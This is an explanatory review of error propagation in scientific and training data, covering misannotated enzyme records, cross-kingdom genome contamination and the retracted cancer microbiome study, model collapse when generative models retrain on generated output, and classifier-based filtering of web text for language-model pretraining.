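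The trusted cutoff could have made the error rates too high. It is the lowest score of any known member of a family, so a genuine member more distantly related than the known ones would fail. To see how much this mattered, Schnoes and colleagues repeated the NR analysis with two looser cutoffs for each family. One was the highest score of any known non-member. The other was low enough to let in some non-members, up to 5% of the sequences. The error rates fell somewhat, but in most families, most of the records first judged wrong were still judged wrong.

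Many of the failures probably missed by a wide margin. A sequence that doesn't match the family profile at all fails test 2, whatever the cutoff in test 4. Some of the sequences that did match also scored far below the cutoff. For example, one record labeled galactonate dehydratase scored 126.6 against a cutoff of 843.6, and it matched the profile for a different enzyme, gluconate dehydratase.

The tests can also miss errors. Melamine deaminase and atrazine chlorohydrolase are bacterial enzymes that match at 98% of positions but catalyse different reactions. Brown and colleagues say they would probably have put the two enzymes in the same family without experiments on both. A wrong label on a protein like this could pass all four tests. Such pairs are uncommon, but because of them the looser cutoffs don't necessarily give the more accurate error rates.

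### Beyond the 37 families

These families are harder to label than most proteins. Brown and colleagues built the larger collection partly as a challenging test for software, and its superfamilies all contain similar enzymes that catalyse different reactions. Schnoes and colleagues warn against applying their error rates to the databases as a whole.

The rates can be correct even though estimates from whole genomes are much lower. Suppose a tenth of a genome's labels belong to difficult superfamilies and 40% of those are wrong, while 5% of the remaining labels are wrong. The overall error rate is then 8.5%, close to Brenner's figure. A genome-wide average can therefore be low even if labels for some kinds of enzyme are highly unreliable.

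Difficult superfamilies may not be rare. Brown and colleagues cite a database of 339 enzyme superfamilies, 49% of which contained families whose EC numbers differed in all four parts. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the share of superfamilies with the same kind of diversity as those they studied.

The 37 families should have been easier than average to label correctly, because biochemists had studied them thoroughly and there was good evidence to work from. Error rates may be higher among less-studied enzymes. In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) later tested one such class in the laboratory and estimated that at least 78% of its sequences were possibly misannotated. Both studies cover only enzymes, and the functions of other proteins are often harder to define precisely.

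The data are also from 2005. The databases have since grown enormously and changed how they assign labels, so the error rates may be too high or too low for today's records. In 2021, Rembeza and Engqvist still described the 37-family analysis as the most comprehensive study of misannotation.

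## Human DNA in microbial genomes and a retracted cancer study

Some database records include DNA from a different organism than the one they name, which biologists call contamination. This is a more basic fault than the one in the mislabelled enzyme records, where the sequences were genuine but had the wrong function attached. Contamination has added thousands of nonexistent proteins to protein databases, and it contributed to the retraction of a cancer study that other papers had cited 610 times.

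### How a human fragment becomes a bacterial protein

Sequencing machines read DNA in short pieces called reads, and assembly software joins overlapping reads into longer stretches called contigs. Most published genomes are drafts, which consist of many contigs whose order is unknown.

Traces of laboratory workers' DNA get into sequencing samples. Human reads don't overlap with bacterial ones, so assembly software usually puts them into separate, small contigs. Unless someone removes these contigs, the laboratory publishes them under the bacterium's name.

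Laboratories can filter out human reads by comparing them with the human reference genome. *Human contamination in bacterial genomes has created thousands of spurious proteins* (Breitwieser, Pertea and colleagues, 2019) explains why some get through. The reference genome of the time lacked many copies of repeats, which are sequences that occur many times in human DNA. In one person's data, about 100 reads covered a typical position in the reference, but more than 157,000 matched a single repeat on chromosome 1. Those reads probably came from over 1,500 copies of the repeat, most of them missing from the reference. A read from a missing copy may match the reference too poorly for a filter to recognise it as human.

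Missing repeats don't explain every case. *Human Contamination in Public Genome Assemblies* (Kryukov and Imanishi, 2016) reports human fragments in 154 of 45,735 genome assemblies. Most of the fragments had been in the human reference genome for over a decade, so a routine check would probably have caught them.

Some human repeats contain a stretch that looks like a gene. Annotation software translates it into a protein sequence, which protein databases then import. Breitwieser and colleagues searched nearly 130,000 bacterial and archaeal genomes in RefSeq for human DNA, including repeats, and found it in 2,250, nearly all of them drafts. These fragments had produced 3,437 spurious protein entries in NR and TrEMBL.

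Spurious proteins from the same repeat are nearly identical, even in distantly related bacteria. Biologists normally take such similarity as a sign that a protein does something important. In one case, 183 proteins, mostly from the bacterium *Chlamydia psittaci*, were named "Nef attachable domain protein". The name came from a human protein record that was itself a translated repeat. NCBI had withdrawn the human gene entry, but the human and bacterial protein records were still in the databases in 2019.

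### Two million contaminated sequences

Human DNA in bacterial genomes is a small part of the contamination problem. In *Terminating contamination*, Steinegger and Salzberg (2020) searched GenBank and RefSeq for DNA from one kingdom in the genomes of another, such as bacterial DNA in an animal genome. Their program, Conterminator, looks for stretches of at least 100 bases that are at least 90% identical in organisms from different kingdoms. Genuine sequences from different kingdoms almost never match this closely, so one of the two is probably in the wrong genome. If one is on a contig shorter than 20,000 bases and the other is on a longer contig, the program labels the one on the shorter contig as the contaminant.

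Conterminator flagged 2,161,746 sequences in GenBank (0.54% of entries) and 114,035 in RefSeq (0.34%). The paper's abstract swaps these two counts. Over 95% of the contamination in GenBank was in eukaryotic genomes. Even the reference genome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, one of the most studied animals, contained about 4,000 bases of *E. coli* DNA.

When Conterminator checks proteins, it groups near-identical ones and treats the kingdom with fewer members in each group as contaminated. Steinegger and Salzberg warn that this rule fails for human repeats. If one human sequence has been copied into many bacterial genomes, as may happen, the program would wrongly flag the human genome. Outlier detection has this weakness when errors are correlated.

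### Microbial signatures of cancer

Many tumour samples contain very little microbial DNA, so a few misassigned human reads can obscure the real signal. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) searched for microbes in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of sequence data from thousands of patients. They reported that most major types of cancer had distinctive microbial signatures in tissue and blood, and that machine-learning classifiers could use these signatures to tell one cancer from another, mostly with 95% to 100% accuracy. The work was key to the founding of a company, Micronoma.

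Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) explain in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* that they became suspicious because some of the microbes made no sense. The most important one for identifying adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, was *Hepandensovirus*, which infects shrimp.

Poore and colleagues started with reads that earlier software had failed to match to the human genome, but many of these were still human. Using a newer, more complete human genome, Gihawi and colleagues found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample in the three cancers they checked. The original study had compared its reads with about 60,000 microbial genomes, including many drafts, but left the human genome out of the database. It therefore counted a human read as bacterial if the read matched a contaminated contig.

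Across 156 bladder samples, the original study reported an average of 560,000 reads from *Streptococcus* and 411,000 from *Mycobacterium*. With a cleaner database that included the human genome, Gihawi and colleagues found averages of 36 and 6.

They then reproduced the error in a single bladder tumour. When they compared its reads with 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes from GenBank, more than 1.4 million read pairs matched, and 98.1% of the matching reads were human. Adding the human genome to the database reduced the matches to 10,792.

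The original team replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that the critics had never tested the original database. When they ran Conterminator on it, only about 1% of the genomes contained human sequence, and excluding every affected genus barely changed the classifiers' accuracy. They attributed the lower counts to the newer human genome, which did not exist at the time of the original work.

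The 1% figure is less reassuring than it looks. Human repeats are so common that a few contaminated contigs can match many reads. In two other databases, Conterminator also found only about half as many contaminated genomes as the team's own, more sensitive tool. The newer human genome lowers the counts by identifying more reads as human, so this explanation also implies that most of the reads first counted as microbial were human.

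Sepich-Poore and colleagues also defended a second method from the original study, which used a smaller database. In a simulation with purely human DNA, this method assigned only 0.003% of reads to microbes. But the head and neck cancer samples averaged about 775 million reads, so at that rate an average sample would have about 23,000 false matches. By comparison, the most abundant genus in the critics' re-analysis of the bladder samples averaged 447 reads.

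### Cancer types in empty columns

The second dispute concerns normalisation, a statistical adjustment that Poore and colleagues used to remove differences between sequencing centres. Only one of the 17,625 samples had any *Hepandensovirus* reads. But after normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical carcinoma samples had the same value for the virus, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. A classifier could find 90% of these cancers with a single threshold.

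Gihawi and colleagues tested how well a classifier could identify cancer types from such values alone. They selected samples and genera for which every raw count was zero, replaced the zeros with the normalised values, and trained classifiers with the original study's code. The classifiers detected a median of 94% of the samples of each cancer type and correctly ruled out 90% of the others. Gihawi and colleagues concluded that normalisation had added information about the cancer type to the data, although they couldn't tell exactly where it had gone wrong.

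Sepich-Poore and colleagues answered that the normalisation software never received the cancer types. They also found that the classifiers did equally well on raw and normalised data within individual sequencing centres.

Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, offered an innocent explanation for the strange values. Both had co-written the earlier reply. They used a simpler transformation that compares each count with the rest of its sample. It replaces a zero with a tiny number, such as 0.000001, divides by the geometric mean of the sample's values, and takes the logarithm. In their simulation, the geometric mean was typically 0.018 in one group of samples and 0.0009 in the other. The same zero therefore became

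ln(0.000001/0.018) ≈ −9.8 in the first group, and

ln(0.000001/0.0009) ≈ −6.8 in the second.

An empty column now separates the two groups perfectly, even though the software never saw the group labels. This transformation produced a similar association in three of the four examples that Gihawi and colleagues highlighted. Austin and Korem stress that their result does not validate the original study or rule out a leak. Salzberg (2025), in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, called their argument a straw man and stood by all his team's findings.

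Austin and Korem's example weakens the test with empty data, because a classifier can succeed on such data without a leak. But it doesn't support the biological claim. In their explanation, the value in an empty column reflects the other counts in the sample, and human reads had inflated most of those counts. The classifiers may have found real differences between samples that had little to do with microbes.

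### Why high test accuracy did not reveal the fault

Researchers usually test a classifier on samples kept out of its training data, to check whether it has merely memorised its training examples. In the cancer study, though, the training and test samples had been processed with the same contaminated database and normalisation. If nearly all adrenocortical carcinoma samples had the same artificial value, so did the ones in the test set. High accuracy showed that a pattern recurred in data processed this way, but not that microbes had caused it.

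Other safeguards had the same limitation. The study's strictest decontamination discarded up to 92.3% of the sequence data, yet *Hepandensovirus* was the top feature for adrenocortical carcinoma in the remaining data. Sepich-Poore and colleagues later shuffled the cancer labels and found that accuracy fell, but this would have happened whether the classifiers had learned a real association or an artefact, because shuffling breaks both.

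Checks that re-analysed the sequencing reads were more informative. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* used a cleaner database on 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer and found that the original microbial counts were often more than 1,000 times too high.

The original team's best evidence also comes from reprocessed reads. Sepich-Poore and colleagues applied a version of the critics' method to 15,512 samples, filtered the results to 294 genera, and still found differences between cancer types. Classifiers distinguished tumours from normal tissue better than chance for several cancers, including stomach and liver cancer, but not for lung cancer. Some microbial differences may therefore be real, which is plausible because *Helicobacter pylori* is known to cause stomach cancer. But performing better than chance is a much weaker result than the near-perfect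 accuracy first reported.

### The retraction and the studies that followed

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. Expert reviewers had confirmed that the evidence no longer supported some of the conclusions, according to the notice quoted in *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (Retraction Watch, 2024). *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Rob Knight, who led the study, said the retraction was warranted but the major conclusions were true.

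By then, more than a dozen other studies had used the data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin had trained models on the normalised counts to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. After the retraction, they re-analysed their data with updated methods and couldn't reproduce their results, so they retracted their paper too (*Retraction Note*). The journal *iMeta* issued an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about another study, which had linked microbes to survival in adrenocortical carcinoma.

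These teams had downloaded a finished table of counts. They could not tell from the table alone which reads were human or which reference genomes were contaminated, although an implausible microbe might have been a clue.

### Screening genomes at submission

NCBI's older checks found contamination in about 12% of the genomes that laboratories submitted in 2022. *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* (Astashyn, Tvedte and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer tool, part of NCBI's Foreign Contamination Screen. On recent genomes, it flagged about four times as much contaminated sequence as the older checks had.

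FCS-GX compares each piece of a genome with a reference collection covering about 48,000 kinds of organism, and flags pieces that appear to come from the wrong group. Its initial search for matches ignores every third base, because that position in a gene often varies between species. This helps it detect contaminants from species that are not in the collection.

In tests, the tool wrongly flagged under 0.02% of sequences. When the researchers withheld the contaminant's own species from the tool, it typically detected 81% to 89% of 1,000-base fragments from bacteria and archaea, but only 17% to 63% of those from eukaryotes.

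In April 2023, Astashyn and colleagues screened nearly 1.6 million genomes in GenBank. They found 36.8 billion bases of suspected contamination, or 0.16% of the total. The affected sequences contained 2.9 million annotated proteins. Half of the suspect bases came from 161 genomes. The contaminated share had stayed steady since 2017 despite better sequencing technology, so the total had grown along with the archive.

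In RefSeq, which NCBI controls, it removed 79,593 sequences from 124 eukaryotic genomes, along with 30,356 proteins annotated on those sequences, and dropped 1,284 genomes of bacteria and archaea. These and earlier efforts reduced the amount of contamination in RefSeq from its 2020 peak by 90% for eukaryotes and 53% for bacteria and archaea. In GenBank, where changes need the submitter's permission, NCBI cleaned 100 genomes and marked 409 others as contaminated. In May 2023, it began phasing in FCS-GX for new submissions to remove most contamination before a genome entered the archive.

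Contaminated references can also cause errors in a screening tool. Conterminator flagged 22,013 sequences in a mouse genome because they matched contaminated records, including a plant sequence that contained mouse DNA. To avoid this problem, NCBI used FCS-GX to screen the tool's own reference collection over several rounds and excluded sequences that looked foreign. FCS-GX therefore helps select the data it later relies on, so a contaminant it misses could remain in the collection and distort future screens.

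## Language models retrained on generated text

Generative models, which produce new examples that resemble their training data, can pass on subtler errors than a copied wrong label. Their output may contain slightly too many examples of one kind and too few of another. When the next model is trained on that output, these distortions can grow with each round and lead to model collapse.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought model collapse to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In what they call early model collapse, a model loses information about rare cases in its data (the tails). In late model collapse, its output looks little like the original data and often has much less variety. Their proofs assume that each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Much of the later disagreement is about what happens when developers also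 keep older data or add new human data.

### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a text of a million words contains the word "quokka" once. A model learns the frequency of every word perfectly and writes a million words of its own. The chance that none of them is "quokka" is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If the next model trains only on the new text and "quokka" isn't in it, neither that model nor any later one trained only on its output can learn the word.

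Shumailov and colleagues call this statistical approximation error and consider it the main cause of collapse. It would disappear if every model could produce unlimited data, but two other causes they describe would remain. A model may be too simple to represent the real pattern, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps, or the training procedure may miss the best fit. In each case, the next model learns its predecessor's mistakes because nothing in the data marks them as mistakes.

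Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how quickly words disappear when each round replaces the whole text with a new one of the same size. Under their bounds, a word that occurred once in the original text has roughly a 1% to 3% chance of surviving 100 rounds, while a word that occurred 1,000 times has a better than 99.99% chance.

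A larger dataset protects common words but not the rarest ones. A word that occurs once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, whether the text has a million words or a trillion. *Position* estimates how long it would take for a model's output to shrink to a single repeated item. In the simplest case, that time grows in proportion to the amount of data, so with a quadrillion tokens (words or word fragments), developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. Even if total collapse is that distant, many rare items would disappear in the first few rounds.

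### A bell curve fitted to itself

The standard mathematical example uses a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, which has only a mean and a variance (a measure of spread). Draw n values from a Gaussian with variance σ², and estimate its variance by averaging the squared distances from the sample's own mean. Because that mean sits in the middle of the sample, the distances come out slightly too small, and the expected estimate is (1 − 1/n)σ². Now draw n new values from the fitted curve, throw the old ones away and repeat. After t rounds the expected variance is

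(1 − 1/n)^t × σ²

With 100 values per round, 100 rounds leave 0.99^100, or 37%, of the original variance.

The standard correction for this bias is to divide by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance at σ² in every round. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1 under this correction. Both are true because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a fall outweighs a rise of the same percentage. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise, for example, leaves 99% of the original variance. After 100 rounds, a typical run has about 36% of its original variance, while a few runs with greatly inflated variance keep the average at 100%. With the uncorrected estimate, a typical run has about 13%.

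The mean also drifts, because each sample's mean differs from the true one by a random amount. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. *Position* points out that the drifting mean causes this growth, not the loss of tails that their definition emphasises. If the variance estimate divides by n instead of n − 1, the variance shrinks fast enough that the mean's expected squared drift can never exceed σ². This choice hardly matters in a single round, but it determines whether the long-run error is finite, even though the variance disappears in both cases.

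Larger samples slow this process. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds before the spread collapses grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, n.

### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned the next model on the generated text. Each generated dataset was as large as the original. They repeated each experiment five times.

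They scored the models by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text reduced it from 115 to 34. When later rounds kept none of the original data, performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with a starting value of 34. *Position* describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which perplexity rose and then levelled off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. A rise from 20 to 28 is 40%, which would fit that range.

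A second set of runs included a random 10% of the original data in every round. Shumailov and colleagues report only minor degradation in these runs, but they also trained the models for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the retained data may not account for the whole difference.

Most of the generated text became more predictable, as measured by the first model, but some of it contained sequences that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

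Part of this decline may come from the researchers' use of beam search to generate the text, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. Beam search would remove unusual wordings from the text even if the model had learned their frequencies perfectly.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied this kind of bias directly, in work they first released in 2023. They used image models and trained each one from scratch. Their measures included precision, which reflects how realistic the generated images are, and recall, which reflects how much of the real images' variety they cover. They compared three loops:

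- In the fully synthetic loop, each model after the first trained only on generated images. With unbiased sampling, both precision and recall fell, and handwritten digits were illegible by the tenth generation. When the researchers favoured typical, high-quality images, precision held up but recall fell faster.
- In the synthetic augmentation loop, each model trained on the original real images plus generated ones. For a face-generating model, the researchers kept the full set of 70,000 real photographs and let the pool of generated faces grow. Quality and variety still declined, only more slowly.
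- In the fresh data loop, each round brought new real images as well as generated ones. With enough fresh data, the models settled at a steady level of quality that didn't depend on how good the first model had been.

A modest amount of generated data even helped in the fresh data loop, because it carried information from real examples seen in earlier rounds. Too much made the model worse than one trained on the fresh real data alone. In simulations with Gaussians, the amount that could be added before this happened was smaller when sampling favoured typical examples.

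### Keeping the old data

Developers don't delete their old data whenever they train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared what happens when generated data either replace the existing data in each round or are added to the original set and kept.

They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The "real" data were therefore already synthetic. Each round started with an untrained model and a newly generated dataset as large as the original. When this dataset replaced the earlier data, the error on held-out stories rose at every model size and sampling setting they tried. When they added it to the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell.

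Accumulation also makes the training set larger and requires more computation in every round. To check whether size explained the result, the researchers trained other models on sets that grew at the same rate but contained only generated text. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered.

A calculation with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between inputs and an output, gives the same ordering. Let d be the number of inputs, T the number of examples added per round, and σ² the variance of the random noise in each output. A model fitted to the real data alone has an expected squared error of σ²d/(T − d − 1). If each round replaces the data, every round adds the same error again, and after n rounds the total is n times the original. If the data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the pool. Its noise moves the fit by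 1/i as much, and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analyzed an intermediate case, in which a purely generated set replaces the old data but grows each round, and found that the error rises with the logarithm of n.

| Rounds | Replaced, same size | Replaced, growing size | Accumulated |
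|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | no limit | no limit | 1.64 |

The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) shows that simple models collapse unless the data either persist or grow quickly enough, so fast growth can prevent collapse even when each round's data replace the last. For the Gaussian, the sample size n must grow somewhat faster than linearly, because the fractions 1/n lost in successive rounds must add up to a finite total.

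Although the error is bounded, it reaches 1.63 times its starting value by round 100 when generated data accumulate in the pool. With the same number of real examples, it would have fallen to a hundredth of its starting value. The generated data don't reduce the error this way because they add no new information about the world.

### Errors that all point the same way

The π²/6 bound also requires noise that is as likely to push the fit up as down. A database that grows by random copying also keeps its old records, yet its error rate never settles, because copying mistakes mostly go in one direction. Generative models can have one-sided errors too. If each model shifts its output by the same amount b in the same direction, round i moves the average of the accumulated pool by b/i, so the total shift, b(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), grows without limit.

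Suppose a small preference for typical examples gives each model's output 5% less variance than the pool it trained on. As the output accumulates in the pool, the pool's variance falls by the same formula as the share of correct labels in the growing database, with 5% as the error per copy. About 100^(−0.05), or 79%, of the variance remains after the pool grows a hundredfold, and 71% after it grows a thousandfold.

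Some experiments fit this pattern. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained an older type of image model on 200,000 photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. By contrast, the error of the researchers' molecule-generating model stayed roughly constant over eight rounds of accumulation.

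Fresh real data limit a one-sided error without removing it. In the same example, the variance stops falling at about 69% of its true value if 10% of every new batch is real, and at 95% if half is real. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It finds that the error from cutting this process short is enough by itself to make the models drift away from the real data, even when every round includes fresh real data.

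### "Strong Model Collapse" and the argument over definitions

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues challenged optimism about mixing real and generated data in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), finding that collapse persists despite the mixing. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes this as a robust negative result. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues argued that even 1% synthetic data can be enough to cause collapse. They also found that larger models can worsen it, although beyond a certain size they may reduce it.

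A simplified version of their regression setting shows how so little data can matter. Suppose a fraction p of the examples comes from a flawed source whose underlying relationship differs from the true one by Δ. With unlimited data, the fitted relationship differs from the true one by pΔ, so its squared error is p²Δ². Adding more data of the same mixture can't reduce this error, whereas with purely real data the error would keep falling towards zero.

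A 1% share from the flawed source does set a minimum error, but that minimum is one ten-thousandth of Δ². Whether it is noticeable depends on how bad the flawed source is and how accurate the model already is. Dohmatob and colleagues define collapse as the point where extra data stop helping, so even a tiny minimum error counts. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only an error that keeps growing, so the two results are compatible.

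*Position*, by Schaeffer and three colleagues, traces much of the dispute to differences like this one. They found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Three are based on the average error, which must rise catastrophically under one definition, rise at all under another, and grow without limit under the third. The other five are a loss of variance, a change in how performance improves with more data, the blurring or disappearance of whole categories, the disappearance of rare cases, and the appearance of things that real data never contain.

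In Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment with real and accumulating generated faces, a standard measure of the gap between real and generated images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They interpreted this as collapse because the gap had grown, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided, since the gap had stopped growing.

*Position* is not a neutral review, because Schaeffer had also co-led the accumulation study. It argues that researchers should give more weight to studies in which data accumulate, quality improves and computing power grows, since developers work under those conditions. It so predicts that average error will not rise catastrophically or without limit. It also predicts that models will lose some rare cases, but doesn't estimate how many or how quickly, and it notes that nobody had connected the other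 kinds of collapse to the choice between replacing and accumulating data. The reassuring results concern average error, so they don't show how well models will retain information about rare diseases or minority languages.

Another assumption that could fail is that computation keeps growing. If developers have only a fixed amount of computation for training, they have to sample from the accumulated pool, and the original data make up less of each sample as the pool grows. *Position* reports that the error still seemed to level off in experiments of this kind, but no one had proved that it must.

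### How much fresh human data is enough

New web pages include both human and generated text, and developers often can't tell them apart. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses this situation for Gaussians. In the paper's setup, each new batch of data mixes real values with values from the latest fitted curve. All batches are kept, and the fitting procedure treats real and generated values alike.

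They proved that the fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when a certain sum is infinite. Each round adds one term to the sum, which is the real share of the new batch multiplied by the batch's share of the whole pool. With batches of equal size, the batch in round t makes up roughly 1/t of the pool. A constant real share of 1% is therefore enough, because the sum is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which is infinite. The real share can also shrink towards zero if it does so slowly, for example in proportion to 1/log t. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, the sum is finite and the fitted curve converges to the wrong curve.

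Turgeman and Tirer also showed that the error can stay small if earlier data is kept. When the process starts with 100 real values and adds only generated values after that, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value. When generated values replace the data each round, the expected variance falls to 37% of the true value after 100 rounds. Turgeman and Tirer would still call the 98% case collapse, because the estimate never reaches the true value.

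Convergence can be extremely slow when most of each batch is generated. If less than half is generated, the squared error in the mean falls at the fastest rate statistically possible, and cutting it tenfold takes about ten times as many rounds. If 90% is generated, the same model implies that the squared error falls only as t^(−0.2), so a tenfold cut takes 100,000 times as many rounds. Detecting and removing generated text could then greatly reduce the amount of data needed, even though the theorem guarantees eventual convergence without it.

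This result looks more hopeful than the one in *Strong Model Collapse* because it assumes that the synthetic source improves. The generated values come from the latest fit, so they become more accurate as the pool does. In Dohmatob and colleagues' setting, the synthetic source stays equally flawed. Old web text from weak models is closer to that setting, while text from each new generation of models is closer to Turgeman and Tirer's, provided the new models are better.

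*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), another theoretical paper, argues that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and cites evidence that adding a small, fixed share is not enough. This does not necessarily contradict Turgeman and Tirer, whose theorem covers an unlimited number of rounds and one simple kind of model. They also trained a diffusion model on small photographs with different shares of real data, and report that the results broadly followed their theory.

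Models also learn from one another's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* represents this as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its data. A model can stay accurate without training on real data if all its sources trace back to a stable source. But in one of the paper's examples, a model trains on both a stable source and a second model that learns only from its own output. The first model collapses despite the stable source because it keeps learning errors from the second.

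Collapse may be irreversible in a loop with no outside data, where a lost word cannot come back. It isn't irreversible in the fresh data loop, in which Alemohammad and colleagues found that later models ended up equally good whatever the first one was like. Strong claims from the early experiments are still repeated without these conditions. For example, Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that collapse is generally considered irreversible and that recovery is nearly impossible.

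### Generated text in pretraining

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the initial phase in which they predict the next token across huge amounts of text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different data mixtures to test how generated text affects this phase.

One study compared training on ordinary web text with training on two kinds of generated text: web pages rephrased by a model, and new passages a model wrote in the style of a textbook. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. But a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone when the data budget was large. Training on textbook-style text alone led to notably higher error on many kinds of real text.

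The difference makes sense if the main danger is losing rare cases. A rephrased page is based on a real page (in biological terms, its copy depth is one), so a rare topic stays in the dataset as long as its source page does. A model that writes textbook passages chooses more of the content itself and may return to common topics too often. However, Kang and colleagues studied only one round of generation, so their results don't cover rephrasing the output of models trained on rephrased text.

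Evidence from the largest models is more indirect. Some of their training data already include generated material. Alemohammad and colleagues found pictures made by several earlier models in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Yet Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models have continued to improve dramatically. This is evidence against a general decline so far, but developers have also been adding computing power and better-filtered data, which could hide some harm from generated examples.

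Overall improvement also doesn't rule out a loss of diversity, because average error can fall while error on rare cases rises. Suppose one token in 1,000 belongs to a rare topic. If the error on those tokens doubles and the error on all the others falls by 1%, the average still falls by 0.9%. Detecting the loss would require a separate test set of rare material, written by people and kept out of training.

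## Classifiers that select web text for training

A training set can also lose rare material before any model trains on it. Developers discard most of the web pages they collect, often using a model-based filter.

### Building a filter

Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a public collection of web snapshots. Simple rules remove duplicates, spam and pages in unwanted languages. Building a model-based filter for the remaining pages takes four steps:

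1. Collect examples of good and bad text. Developers either pick a collection they consider good, such as Wikipedia, and contrast it with random web pages, or ask a large language model to score a sample of pages.
2. Train a small classifier to reproduce those judgements, because running the large model on every page would cost too much.
3. Run the classifier over the whole collection.
4. Keep the pages that score above a threshold.

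Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used a large model's scores to build FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text. They started with FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of English text, and had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They prompted Llama to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

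Their classifier uses an existing network to turn each page into a list of numbers called an embedding, then uses a linear regression to predict Llama's rating from those numbers. The team trained the regression on 410,000 of the ratings and kept the other 50,000 for testing. They then rounded the predictions and kept every page that scored at least 3. This removed about 91% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens. A threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

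Penedo and colleagues measured the benefit by training models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. Filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects on which guessing would score 25%. It also raised accuracy from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The larger gain on ARC fits the prompt, which asked for grade-school knowledge.

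DCLM (DataComp for Language Models) is a project for comparing ways to select training data. Its filter, described in *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), relies on chosen examples instead of scores. The filter is a fastText classifier, which needs very little compute and here uses words and pairs of neighbouring words as input. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples and half random web pages that had passed the simple rules. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of model-written instructions and answers, and from popular posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

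Li and colleagues kept the 10% of documents with the highest scores. Their whole pipeline reduced 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, or 1.6% of the original. Much of that loss happens before the classifier runs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that the simple rules alone leave 13% of the tokens.

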